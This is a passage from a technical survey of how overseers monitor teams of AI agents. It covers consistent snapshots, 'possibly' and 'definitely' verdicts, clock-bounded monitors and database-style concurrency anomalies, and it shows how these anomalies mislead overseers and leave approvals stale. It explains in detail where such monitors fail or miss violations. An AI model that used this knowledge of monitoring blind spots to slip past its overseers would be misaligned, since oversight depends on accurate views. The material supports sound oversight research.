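Suppose A starts a snapshot at 11:00:02, just before the handover. A records that it holds the permission, sends B a marker, and sends the permission a second later. The marker arrives first, so B records that it doesn't hold the permission, and the snapshot shows A as the only holder.

Suppose instead that B starts the snapshot at 11:00:04, while the permission is in transit. B records that it doesn't hold the permission and sends A a marker. The permission reaches B at 11:00:05, and because A's marker hasn't arrived yet, B adds the permission to its record of the channel from A. A then receives B's marker, records that it no longer holds the permission, and sends its own marker, which closes B's record of the channel. The snapshot shows one permission, in transit from A to B.

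A snapshot can record a state that the team was never in. Suppose each agent keeps a list of its open orders, and D has chairs on order for $1,500. At 11:10:00, C orders desks for $1,800. At 11:10:05, D cancels the chairs. Neither has heard from the other. A snapshot starts at C at 11:09:59, and the first marker reaches D at 11:10:06. The snapshot records C before the desk order and D after the cancellation, for a total of $0. The real total went from $1,500 to $3,300 to $1,800 and was never zero. The snapshot is still consistent, because no message shows that C ordered before D cancelled.

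Chandy and Lamport proved that the recorded state is always one the system could have passed through. Swapping concurrent events in the actual run gives another valid run that has the same start and end and passes through the recorded state. This makes snapshots reliable for detecting stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock in which agents wait for one another forever. A deadlock in the snapshot still exists when the snapshot ends, and if the snapshot shows none, there was none when it began, though one may have formed since. A snapshot can miss overspending that lasts five seconds, because that is not a stable property.

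### "Possibly" and "definitely"

To catch a brief violation, a monitor has to consider every state the team might have passed through. The example of the desks and chairs has four such states.

| | Chairs on order | Chairs cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| **No desks on order** | $1,500 | $0 |
| **Desks on order** | $3,300 | $1,800 |

The team's open orders began at $1,500 and ended at $1,800, and in between they totaled either $3,300 or $0. Suppose the company's rule caps open orders at $3,000. Cooper and Marzullo define two verdicts for such cases. The rule was *possibly* broken if at least one sequence of events that fits the records includes a violation, and *definitely* broken if every such sequence does. Here the monitor can report "possibly" but not "definitely".

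Messages between C and D can rule out some combined states. If C had told D about the desks, and D had cancelled the chairs in response, the $0 state would have been impossible and the monitor could report "definitely". If D had cancelled the chairs first and told C, and C had then ordered the desks, the $3,300 state would have been impossible and even "possibly" would be false.

A monitor that raises an alarm on "possibly" catches every violation that the records cover, because the actual order of events is always among the orders it considers. It also raises false alarms about violations that could have happened but didn't. Cooper and Marzullo were writing about debugging, where such an alarm is still useful because it almost certainly points to a bug. It is less useful to an overseer deciding whether to stop C right now.

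A monitor that waits for "definitely" has the opposite weakness. Every violation it reports really occurred, but it misses real violations that another possible order of events would have avoided, as with the $3,300 above. It misses more when agents rarely communicate, because their records rule out few orders.

Both verdicts concern the past, so the violation may be over by the time the monitor reports it. Cooper and Marzullo therefore add a third verdict, "currently". Before an agent does anything that could end the condition, it notifies the monitor and waits for permission. This needs little computing but delays the agents. Where the delay would be too long, they suggest letting a local device act first and report afterward, such as a pressure sensor wired to close a shutoff valve. The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be a spending limit in the software that carries out its tool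 calls.

### The number of combinations

An agent with 50 events in its history has 51 possible states, counting the one before the first event. Four such agents allow up to

$$51^4 = 6{,}765{,}201$$

combinations. At 3.75 seconds per step and one event per step, that is about three minutes of work. Ten agents would allow about $10^{17}$. Messages rule out some of the combinations, but agents mostly work in parallel because they don't need to talk much.

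This problem may be unavoidable in general. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) adapts an earlier proof to show that, unless P = NP, no monitor can check every possible rule accurately, in polynomial time and without disturbing the system.

Many useful rules are easier to check. Efficient methods exist for rules that forbid a condition at one agent from coinciding with a condition at another. For example, checking "No two agents hold the payment permission" in a team of four requires checking six pairs. Agents can also reduce the number of combinations by reporting only events that might affect the rule. If five of each agent's 50 events involve the permission, the team has at most $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations.

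Clocks help much more. If the agents' clocks never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and $b$'s timestamp is more than $\varepsilon$ later than $a$'s, then $a$ happened before $b$, even if no message connects them. When the timestamps of all 200 events are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, their order is fully known and the team passes through just 201 states.

Timestamps narrow down the possible combined states unusually well for AI agents because the agents are slow. The 2017 experiments assume by default that clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds. If four agents produce 200 events at random moments over three minutes, only about two pairs of consecutive events will fall within 10 milliseconds of each other. Each pair adds one possible state, for a total of about 203 instead of 6.8 million. The timestamps must record when each action took effect, not when the model began working on it.

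With clocks like these, a monitor can also show the team as it was at a chosen time, if it knows that all the relevant events have arrived. Stream-processing software determines this with a watermark, a notice that no more events from before a certain time will arrive. The watermark for the whole team is the earliest of the agents' watermarks. Once it passes 11:00:04, the screen can show the payment permission as it stood at 11:00:04, in transit from A to B. Cooper and Marzullo's algorithm has a similar rule based on vector clocks, which the monitor uses to determine when it has all the states at a given number of events from the start, and when it can drop old ones.

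Watermarks keep the number of combinations from growing with the length of the run. Each agent adds about three events in 10 seconds, so if the monitor finalizes its verdict that often, it has at most $4^4 = 256$ combinations to check, even if the clocks can't order the events within that interval. The monitor must include events within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary in the checks on both sides of it.

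The drawback is that the whole screen is as old as its slowest source. If D's reports arrive 40 seconds late, a consistent view of the team is 40 seconds old, even if the other three agents report within 5. An agent with nothing to report also has to keep sending notices, or the watermark will stop advancing. Some systems estimate the watermark from typical delays, so an event that arrives later than estimated can overturn a verdict.

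### How well such monitors work

A monitor's accuracy depends on how well it allows for clock error. Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, calculated what happens if it uses only messages and ignores clocks. The monitor looks for moments when a condition is true at all $n$ processes at once. Suppose each condition becomes true with probability $\beta$ in any millisecond and lasts one millisecond, while the clocks in fact agree to within $\varepsilon$ milliseconds. The share of alarms that could really have happened is

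$$\left(1 - (1-\beta)^{\varepsilon}\right)^{n-1} .$$

With four agents, conditions that come true about once a second, and a clock error within 10 milliseconds, about one alarm in a million is false. With 50 processes, the share of false alarms jumps from 27% to 83% as the clock error grows from about 3.6 to 5.6 seconds, so a small misjudgement of the error in that range makes a big difference. A monitor set for a smaller clock error than the real one will miss real violations.

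Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, measured this trade-off and found a way to reduce it. Their first layer, which needs little computation, processes events in timestamp order. When a value changes, it treats the old value as possibly still current for a further period $\gamma$, up to the full clock error. The researchers simulated ten processes whose conditions were all true at once on 71 occasions.

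| Length of $\gamma$ | Alarms | Real violations found | Real violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the clock error | 15 | 3 | 68 |
| Half of it | 572 | 44 | 27 |
| Three quarters of it | 2,827 | 71 | 0 |
| All of it | 5,651 | 71 | 0 |

A person who had to investigate 5,651 alarms to find 71 real ones would soon stop looking. The second layer passes each suspicious stretch of time to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver also accounts for messages, which the first layer ignores, and removes all the false alarms. Because the solver runs only on the suspicious stretches, the two layers together need 85–95% less computation than running the solver on everything.

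In an example from the 2017 paper, one process uses a shared resource from time 45 to 50 and another uses it from 55 to 60. If the clocks may differ by more than 5, the two uses might have overlapped. But if the first process sent a message at 51 that the second received at 54, they can't have overlapped, however bad the clocks are. A logged handover message would likewise settle whether the purchasing team had two holders at once.

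*Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) covers more complicated rules, those with time limits, in transactions that span several blockchains with no common clock. The number of possible orders of events can become unmanageable even when clock error is bounded, so *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) tracks a set of possible values for each uncertain period instead of finding exact answers.

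### Monitoring an eventually consistent store

When the shared state sits in an eventually consistent store, the monitor must also handle copies that may disagree. Nguyen, Charapko and colleagues (2019), in *Using Weaker Consistency Models with Monitoring and Recovery for Improving Performance*, built monitors for Voldemort, LinkedIn's open-source key-value store. They aimed to run programs that need sequential consistency on faster, eventually consistent settings, watch for any resulting harm, and undo it.

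On every server, a small detector intercepts writes that might affect a rule. It sends a monitor the relevant values and the period during which they held, marked with vector clocks. The monitor looks for a consistent cut in which the rule is broken, so it can report only that the rule was "possibly" broken. If the servers hold different versions of a value, the monitor checks them all, and if it can't determine whether two periods overlapped, it treats them as overlapping. Both choices lead to more false alarms in order to avoid missing violations.

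Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a program that colours the points of a large network so that no two neighbours match. Several clients work on the network at once, but no two may update neighbouring points at the same time. With servers in Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt, the program handled 57–78% more requests on eventually consistent settings than on sequentially consistent ones. In 9,000 seconds there were two violations, and the monitors found each in about 2.2 seconds. Monitoring usually slowed the servers by less than 4%, and by 8% at most.

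Two violations are too few to judge the speed of detection, so the researchers also ran a test designed to cause many, with all the servers in one region. The monitors detected 99.93% of 20,647 violations within 50 milliseconds. The slowest detection took 17 seconds, long enough for an agent that takes 3.75 seconds per step to complete four more steps.

The harm could be undone because each client did all its reading first and wrote its results at the end. A task took at least 22 seconds, so the alarm usually came before the client had written anything, and the client could start again. Near the end of the colouring job, when few points were left, clients kept hitting the same conflicts after each restart, and the job almost stalled. The researchers switched the clients to sequential consistency for that last part, and the whole job still finished 10–20% faster.

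A purchasing agent that compares prices for a minute before placing an order works similarly, so an alarm within three seconds would often reach it in time. Once the supplier has the order, restoring the ledger won't help. Nguyen and colleagues likewise consider their own method unsuitable if other programs have already used the results.

### What status reports from AI agents provide

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for showing the state of an agent team. Version 0.1 came out in October 2026 as a draft for discussion. Agents send short events to a status server whenever their state changes. A dashboard first fetches a snapshot of all the agents, then receives each change as the server processes it. Every event has a timestamp and a sequence number. Guardrails, supervisors and other agents can also report on an agent,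 so the overseer doesn't depend only on the agent's own reports.

Here, "snapshot" means the latest report from each agent, which isn't necessarily a consistent cut. The protocol tracks, for example, which agent has the floor, meaning the right to speak in a group conversation. The floor works much like the payment permission. Suppose a planning agent yields the floor to a critic agent, and each reports its own change in a separate event. If the critic's event reaches the server first, the dashboard shows two speakers.

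The sequence numbers don't prevent this, because each sender numbers its events about each agent separately. They order the planner's events among themselves but not relative to the critic's. The timestamps could order events across agents if the clocks were close enough, but the draft sets no limit on clock error. It also includes no vector clocks and no record of the messages between agents, so a dashboard can't test whether a combination is consistent.

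An operator could fix much of this within the draft's rules. The draft allows the program that manages the floor to report every change on the agents' behalf, and if that program sends its reports in order, a dashboard won't show two speakers. Servers must also preserve and forward any extra fields an operator adds, which could include vector clocks. These would show which agents had heard from which, but not what the agents said, so they would comply with the protocol's rule against carrying the content of conversations.

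The draft does cover agents that stop reporting. Each agent is expected to send a signal at a fixed interval of between 1 second and 5 minutes. After two and a half intervals without one, the server marks the agent as unreachable and should label its last known task and floor states as stale. Until then, the dashboard shows those states unlabeled beside the other agents' current ones, for up to 12.5 minutes at the longest interval.

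## Interference between agents and the oversight failures it causes

An overseer with a current, consistent view can still misjudge a team whose agents interfere with one another. For example, when C's and D's orders left the ledger's balance $500 too high, neither agent's log contained a mistake. An overseer who looks for the agent at fault will probably blame one that did nothing wrong, and the same ledger error can happen again the next day.

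### Four database anomalies

The SQL standard of 1992 defined isolation levels by the errors, or anomalies, that each level prevents. Berenson and colleagues showed that these definitions failed to describe several popular isolation levels, and they identified more anomalies. Four of the known anomalies matter most for teams of agents.

In a lost update, two agents read the same value, each computes a new one, and the second write erases the first. C's $500 order disappeared from the ledger this way.

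Read skew occurs when someone reads two related items, one before a change and one after it. Suppose the company splits a budget into $1,000 for hardware and $1,000 for software. The overseer reads the hardware balance, agent C moves $600 from hardware to software, and the overseer then reads the software balance. The two readings add up to $2,600, although the total budget was $2,000 throughout.

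Write skew occurs when two actions together break a rule, even though each is allowed by the state it read. Suppose two accounts hold $2,000 in total, and either balance may fall below zero as long as their sum doesn't. Agent C reads both balances and orders $1,500 of hardware from one account, while agent D reads both and orders $1,500 of software from the other. Either order alone would leave $500, but together they overspend by $1,000. Two approvals can break a rule together in the same way.

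A phantom is an item that appears after someone has searched for items of its kind. C and D each search the ledger for an open order for monitors, find none, and place one. Locking the entries that the searches returned would not have prevented the duplicate order, because the searches returned no entries.

### Dependencies and cycles

Atul Adya's doctoral thesis of 1999 defined anomalies by the dependencies between pieces of work. There are three kinds, which Lyu and colleagues also use for agents:

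- Write-read ($wr$): one agent reads a value that another wrote.
- Write-write ($ww$): one agent overwrites a value that another wrote.
- Read-write ($rw$), also called an antidependency: one agent overwrites a value that another has already read.

Each dependency determines which of two pieces of work must come first in any one-at-a-time order equivalent to the run. For example, if D read the balance before C changed it, D must come before C. Each dependency can be drawn as an arrow from the earlier piece of work to the later one. The run is serializable, meaning that such an order exists, unless the arrows form a cycle, which would require a piece of work to come before itself.

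With $O$ for the overseer, the four examples give these cycles:

- Lost update: $D \xrightarrow{rw} C \xrightarrow{ww} D$
- Read skew: $O \xrightarrow{rw} C \xrightarrow{wr} O$
- Write skew: $C \xrightarrow{rw} D \xrightarrow{rw} C$
- Phantom: $C \xrightarrow{rw} D \xrightarrow{rw} C$, where each agent read the result of a search

Each of these cycles includes an antidependency, which depends on what an agent read, so a log that records only writes can't reveal any of the cycles.

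### Khan's catalogue for language-model agents

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* adapts this approach to language-model agents. Khan notes that, besides having a slow generation phase, agents differ from database transactions because the tools available to them may change while they work and many of their actions, such as emails and payments, can't be undone. Khan presents the catalogue's five entries as relatives of known anomalies rather than as new theory.

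The first is stale generation. Suppose operation $i$ reads a set of items $R_i$ at time $r_i$ and commits its writes at time $w_i$, and operation $j$, by a different agent, writes a set of items $W_j$ at time $w_j$. Let $v_i(c)$ be the value of item $c$ that $i$ read and $u_j(c)$ the value that $j$ wrote. Stale generation occurs if, for some item $c$ in both $R_i$ and $W_j$,

$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad\text{and}\quad v_i(c) \neq u_j(c).$$

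One agent reads an item, another changes it while the first is still generating, and the first then commits work based on the old value. For example, if agent A reads the delivery address for a laptop order and agent B changes it while A is drafting the order, the laptops go to the old office.

This condition covers more than the database definition of an anomaly. A's order and B's change of address would be valid if they ran one at a time, with A first, so even a serializable database could accept both. Khan also shows that reading from a proper snapshot doesn't prevent the problem, because what A read was correct at the time. To prevent it, the system has to ensure that nothing A read changes before A commits.

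The other four entries are easier to describe with examples:

- Phantom tool: C plans to pay with a company-card tool, an administrator removes the tool while C is generating, and C then calls a tool that no longer exists.
- Causal cascade: the overseer withdraws a plan for a second office, but D has already read the plan, and D's order for desks stands.
- Tool-effect reordering: A asks to cancel an old order and then place a new one, but the new one reaches the supplier first. The supplier rejects it as a duplicate and then cancels the old one, so the company has no order at all.
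- Split view: two agents read different replicas at the same time and get different balances.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related hazard, the stale correction. One agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The third agent's log shows it following the only instructions it had.

### What the overseer sees

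The table gives an example of each anomaly in the purchasing team. The wrong interventions in the last column are inferences from how each case would look to an overseer, because the experiments described below didn't record what human overseers did.

| Anomaly | What the overseer sees | Why each agent's log looks correct | Likely wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | A balance $500 higher than the orders imply | C and D each read the latest balance and subtracted the right amount | Approve a purchase that the real balance can't cover |
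| Read skew | $2,600 in a budget of $2,000 | C took $600 from one balance and added it to the other | Freeze C for inventing money |
| Write skew | A broken limit, though no single order exceeds it | Each agent checked both balances and left $500 | Stop whichever agent ordered last |
| Phantom | Two orders for the same monitors | Each agent searched first and found nothing | Tell the agents to search first, which they did |
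| Stale generation | Laptops on their way to the old office | A used the address it had read | Stop A for ignoring the new address |
| Phantom tool | A call to a forbidden or missing tool | The tool was on the list when C chose it | Treat C as malfunctioning or as testing its limits |
| Causal cascade | A desk order for an office that nobody is opening | D read the plan while it was in force | Stop D for disobeying, and miss other work based on the plan |
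| Tool-effect reordering | Correct steps in the transcript, but no order at the supplier | A requested the steps in the right order | Blame the supplier, or rewrite A's instructions |
| Split view | Two agents reporting different balances | Each reported what its replica contained | Distrust one of the agents |

Several of these mistakes would be particularly unfortunate if the overseer is watching for misbehaviour. C's call to a missing tool looks just like an attempt to use a tool C knows it isn't allowed to use. To tell the two apart, the overseer needs to know which tools were on the list when C began generating, and a log of the call alone doesn't include that.

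### Stale generation in the overseer

An overseer built on a language model also reads, generates and acts, so the same thing can happen to it. Suppose that such an overseer handles the laptop request and reads a balance of $4,000 directly from the primary at 10:00:05. B's order reduces the balance to $3,200 at 10:00:22, and the overseer writes its approval at 10:00:25. Because the balance changed between the reading and the approval, this is a case of stale generation, even though the standby played no part in it. Anyone who audits the overseer's reasoning will find a correct reading followed by a correct comparison.

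In one of Khan's experiments, an editor agent and a reviewer agent shared a document, and the reviewer often read it before the editor had written anything. Khan reran the agents' prompts, replacing the old value with the newer one, and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases. An engineer agent in another workload changed its decision in only 18 of 33 cases, because it could often work from other information. The editor, whose writing didn't depend on what it had read, didn't change its decision in any of 100 cases. A language model judged whether the free-text decisions differed, and a person who checked 60 of its judgments agreed with 59.

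An overseer, like the reviewer, gives a verdict on what it has read. But the 43 out of 43 result comes from an extreme case in which the reviewer assessed an empty document. Khan also ran a controlled test in which both the old and the new values contained information, and an agent had to assign one of three priorities. The priority changed in 150 of 200 cases, nearly always because the two values lay on different sides of a decision boundary. The laptop decision also has a boundary, since the company can still afford the $3,000 purchase after a drop from $4,000 to $3,200, but not after a drop to $2,500.

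An overseer's decision can also be right but have too little effect. Khan ran 600 sessions in which one agent wrote a plan, a second carried it out, and a supervisor agent decided whether to withdraw it. The share of plans withdrawn varied by model, from none with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.5% with Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, the second agent's work remained in place unless the system had been tracking which work depended on the plan. This follows from the design, because withdrawing a plan does not by itself affect the work based on it. A supervisor that sees a withdrawn plan disappear therefore has no reason to think its consequences have disappeared too.

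### A faulty canary release

Lyu and colleagues measured a case in which two agents succeeded at their own tasks but left a fault that neither would have left alone. The agents worked on a live Kubernetes cluster where a faulty update had caused three services, including one called geo, to run a bad image (a packaged version of a program). The repairer agent had to find and fix every affected service. The releaser agent had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. Its instructions were to use whatever image geo was using.

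The whole sequence took seconds.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | Three services have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | The repairer lists the services | It plans to fix those three |
| 4.5 s | The releaser reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The releaser creates the canary | A fourth item now has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | The repairer fixes the three services | The canary still has the bad image |

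Both agents then reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the fault would have appeared only once the company began sending traffic to the canary.

Running the two agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided the problem. If the repairer had finished before the releaser began, the releaser would have copied a good image. If the releaser had finished first, the repairer would have found four bad images and fixed them all. In the actual run, the releaser read an image that the repairer then replaced, and the repairer made a list that was missing the canary. These are two antidependencies in opposite directions, the same cycle as in write skew, and the second involves a phantom. Telling the agents to change separate things would not have helped, because they were already doing so.

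Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems slightly too strong, because the repairer's final check listed the new canary, and the repairer decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. An overseer might have too, but only if it compared the canary with the repaired service instead of reading the two reports. The critical period, from the releaser's reading to the repair, lasted 3.7 seconds, compared with 20 seconds between the purchasing overseer's reading of the balance and its approval of the laptops.

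When the canary later fails, an overseer would naturally suspect the releaser, which created it with a bad image. But the releaser's log shows that it read the image and copied it, as instructed. The overseer might forbid that agent to create canaries, but the next agent with the same instructions could repeat the error.

This case is one of ten built by taking a task from an existing benchmark and adding a second task designed to conflict with it. Agents working on these pairs at the same time without any coordination reached an acceptable final state in only 13% of trials. Because every pair was designed to conflict, this figure doesn't measure how often agents' tasks conflict in practice.

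### Lost and reordered work in released software

Some of these errors have turned up in software that people use. ByteDance's deer-flow, an open-source agent application, has an open bug report from May 2026 about a to-do list that is visible while the agents work but vanishes when they finish. Khan reproduced the bug with the project's own code. A later workflow step returned an empty value for the list, and LangGraph, the underlying framework, kept the last value written, so two to-do items disappeared without an error message. Adding a rule for merging the values preserved both items, but the rule clashed with another component that defined the same list differently.

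Khan classes this as a lost update. It is a loose example, because the later step would erase the list even if nothing else were running. But as with other lost updates, an overseer would see a finished job with no sign that some of the work is missing.

Khan tested Letta, a system that gives agents a shared memory, by asking four agents to read a shared plan at the same time and each add a next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions were lost, leaving an average of one per round. Letta's documentation warns that concurrent edits can lose updates. LangGraph reports an error when two parallel steps write the same item, and Khan found 34 outside projects whose bug reports or code changes mention that error. This count does not include silent losses, which produce no message to search for.

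Khan also found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph's standard component for running tools. The test task needed five steps in a fixed order, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. If a model requests several steps in one turn, the component starts them all together, and each takes effect when it finishes. GPT-4o mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and they took effect out of order in 22. In some of those 22 runs, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time, and its steps never took effect out of order.

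Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. More important for oversight, the component lists results in the transcript in the order the model made the requests, regardless of the order in which the requests took effect. Across all models, 33 turns contained several requests. The actual order differed from the intended order in 24 of them, but the transcript showed the intended order in all 33, so a person who reviewed every line of it would have found nothing wrong.

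### Measured rates

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads on GPT-4o and counted the sessions in which stale generation occurred. It occurred in 1% of sessions where a planner finished before an executor began, 35% where three agents handled a support ticket, and 100% where an editor and a reviewer shared a document. The 1% and 100% figures reflect how Khan built the workloads, because the planner and executor worked in strict sequence, while the editor and reviewer both had to read the document before either could write. Only the 35% figure depended much on what the agents did, and it comes from one small team on one model.

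In a further test, Khan modelled six workloads on published examples for agent frameworks, without designing them to cause errors. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace they could all edit, and in none of the 500 sessions without one. This contrast is partly due to the definition, since stale generation requires something that can change. The 90% rate is still informative because sharing an editable workspace is an ordinary way to organize agents. It is also an upper limit on the rate of harm, because an agent may not rely on what it has read. In the editor and reviewer sessions, 43 of the 143 cases flagged by Khan's detector changed a decision.

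*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, compared teams of coding agents that were assigned subtasks in advance with teams that divided the work among themselves. Each job had twenty subtasks, and each team had up to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The median number of failed tests was 4 with assigned subtasks and 19 without. Teams that divided the work themselves were also slower, with a median speed 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks.

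The self-coordinating agents edited the same file at the same moment and erased one another's work. They also rewrote files that teammates had finished in an earlier round, and started on subtasks before the code those subtasks needed was ready. Only the simultaneous edits caused lost updates in the strict sense. An agent that rewrites a finished file may have an up-to-date view of it but misunderstand who is responsible for it. So the gap between 19 and 4 reflects poor coordination in general, including interference between reads and writes, and the study gives no separate figure for that interference.

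A failed test looks like bad code, so an overseer may mistakenly replace the agent that wrote the code or switch to a better model. But the gap appeared with all three models, and the assigned teams had far fewer failures without any change of model.

### The dispute over MAST

Researchers disagree about how many failures of agent teams are concurrency failures, and both sides cite the same study. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025, sorts failures in recorded runs of agent teams into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how failures in more than 200 runs divide among MAST's three main categories: 41.77% were specification problems, 36.94% were "inter-agent misalignment", and 21.30% were problems with checking the result.

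In their position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues attribute the 36.9% to concurrency and name "stale reads, inconsistent state" as the root cause. Lyu and colleagues also cite the figure and say it includes cases where agents act on the same resource unaware of each other. Khan disagrees, finding that no failure type in MAST corresponds directly to any of the five anomalies.

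The failure types within the disputed category support Khan. As defined in *LumiMAS* (2025), they include restarting a conversation and losing its context, drifting from the task, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. None refers to timing or concurrent access. A stale read could cause some of these failures, since an agent that hasn't yet received a correction will seem to ignore it. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST's categories, attributes only 1.9% of failures to ignored input and 0.8% to withheld information, out of 32.3% for the whole category. Drifting from the task accounts for 7.4% and failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%, and neither requires a second agent to be writing at the same time.

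Yang and colleagues also argue that current evaluations can't distinguish failures of capability from failures of concurrency, and call for new benchmarks that can. If they are right, MAST's totals can't show what share of failures come from concurrency, which undercuts their own use of the figure. A comparison they cite from a system called CAID is better evidence. Coding agents scored 63.3% when each had its own working copy and the system checked the merged result, but 55.5% when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so sharing a workspace cancelled out the benefit of having a team.

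Khan tested this more directly by running a detector on MAST's public recordings. The detector found no stale generation in 600 runs, which puts the true rate in runs of that kind below 0.61% with 95% confidence. However, only a small fraction of those runs had one agent reading a shared item before another wrote it, so most could not have contained stale generation. Khan could convert only 48% of the recordings into a form the detector could read, including only 13 of 597 from one framework. Khan suspects that the unconverted recordings also lack the conditions for stale generation but hasn't checked.

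*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes MAST's systems as sharing a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs the agents. The shared workspace makes interference possible, but an orchestrator can prevent it by letting only one agent act at a time. MAST is therefore weak evidence either way about teams that write to the same state in parallel. How the work is arranged is a better guide for those teams. Of the sixteen common arrangements of agents Khan examined, six let one agent read something that another was changing. When run in parallel, each of the six produced stale generation in 20 out of 20 trials on each of three models, while the other ten never did.

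### Finding anomalies in incomplete logs

Database testers have tools for finding such errors from the outside. *Elle* (2020) describes a tool that takes a record of what each transaction read and wrote, works out the dependencies, and searches for cycles. It sorts what it finds into classes based on Adya's. A cycle with exactly one antidependency, such as a lost update or read skew, belongs to G-single, while write skew belongs to G2. The tool also lists the transactions in the cycle so a person can check the result. Yang and colleagues suggest that an external monitor could check the histories of agent teams in a similar way.

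Agents' logs are usually incomplete. If the records are accurate and their dependencies form a cycle, the overseer can still conclude that no one-at-a-time order explains the run, because missing records can only add dependencies. If the overseer finds no cycle, the result is inconclusive, because there may be one that passes through a read nobody logged.

The missing share can be very large. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which reconstructs what agents have read from their web traffic, could not see 74% of the reads in one coding workload. To find a case of write skew, a detector needs both of the reads involved. If each read has a 26% chance of appearing in the log, independently of the others, the chance that both appear is

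$$0.26^2 \approx 0.07 .$$

A clean result from such a log is very weak evidence that the agents did not interfere, because the log may be missing whole groups of reads. If it leaves out an entire kind of tool, for instance, the detector could miss every case.

The order of changes is easy to recover from a list that only grows, because each reading includes all the earlier entries. *Elle*'s method supports only limited conclusions about values that each write replaces, such as a balance. If two agents set the balance to $3,300 at different times, an overseer who later reads $3,300 can't tell whose write it came from. A ledger that gives every entry its own number avoids this problem.

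Missing writes can cause false alarms in other detectors. When a log doesn't record which work depended on which, Khan's detector for causal cascades looks for values that an agent read but no surviving write produced. A cancelled plan leaves such a value behind, but so does an unlogged opening balance. Khan's remedy is to log starting values as if they were writes.

Even a complete log may not let the overseer reconstruct what happened. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a shared memory that scores conflicting claims and marks one of them as active. Submitting the same operations one at a time led to the same final state in every run, but submitting them concurrently led to that state in 30% of runs on one workload and never on two others. The memory kept every update, and only the choice of active claim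 varied. An overseer who replays such a log one entry at a time may therefore see a different active claim from the one the agents had.

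## Approvals that are out of date when they take effect

Write skew can affect approvals as well as orders. An overseer, or a program that applies spending rules, may approve two purchases that the company could afford separately but not together. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization, in which a system acts on a permission after the state that justified it has changed. A stale approval is a stale authorization given by a person, and the state has more time to change while the system waits for that person.

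A stale approval differs from an approval based on a stale view. Suppose again that $4,000 is left and the overseer approves laptops for $3,000 at 10:00:25. If B spent $1,500 at 10:00:22, the approval was wrong when the overseer gave it, because the screen was behind. If B spends the $1,500 after the approval but before A places the order, the approval was right when given but stale by the time A orders. A current screen would prevent only the first error.

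### Two transfers and one limit

In Peng and Wu's example, a team can spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another asks to transfer 1 from Bob's.

| Step | Event | Team's spending afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule checks Alice's transfer: 9 + 1 = 10, so it is allowed | 9 |
| 2 | The rule checks Bob's transfer: 9 + 1 = 10, so it is allowed | 9 |
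| 3 | Alice's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | Bob's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct for the state they read. A system that looks for conflicts by comparing the accounts each transfer changes will find none, because one transfer debits Alice and the other debits Bob. The transfers conflict over the team's daily total. Each changes that total after the other's check has read it, which creates two antidependencies in opposite directions, as in write skew.

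Putting the rule in a separate policy engine doesn't help by itself. Usually, the application looks up the total, sends it to the engine with the request, and makes the transfer if the engine returns "allow". The engine compares 9 + 1 with 10 correctly, but it can't stop the total from changing afterward.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu define a correctness condition, policy-state serializability, that excludes such cases. The policy state is the set of facts that the rules depend on. A run meets the condition if its finished operations can be put in a one-at-a-time order that explains the run, and in which each decision is the one the rules would have given just before that operation's turn.

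Let $S_i$ be the policy state before operation $i$ in that order, $r_i$ the request, $Q$ the lookup that fetches the facts the rules need, and $P$ the rules. Every recorded decision must satisfy

$$d_i = P\big(r_i,\, Q(S_i, r_i)\big),$$

and the state must then change according to

$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, r_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow},\\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny}, \end{cases}$$

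where $E$ is the effect of the operation. The order must also produce the same effects and final state as the actual run and, as in strict serializability, match real time.

The two transfers fail this test. If Alice's goes first, the total is 10 when Bob's is checked, so the rule would deny Bob's. If Bob's goes first, the rule would deny Alice's. The run recorded two "allow" decisions, and neither order gives that result.

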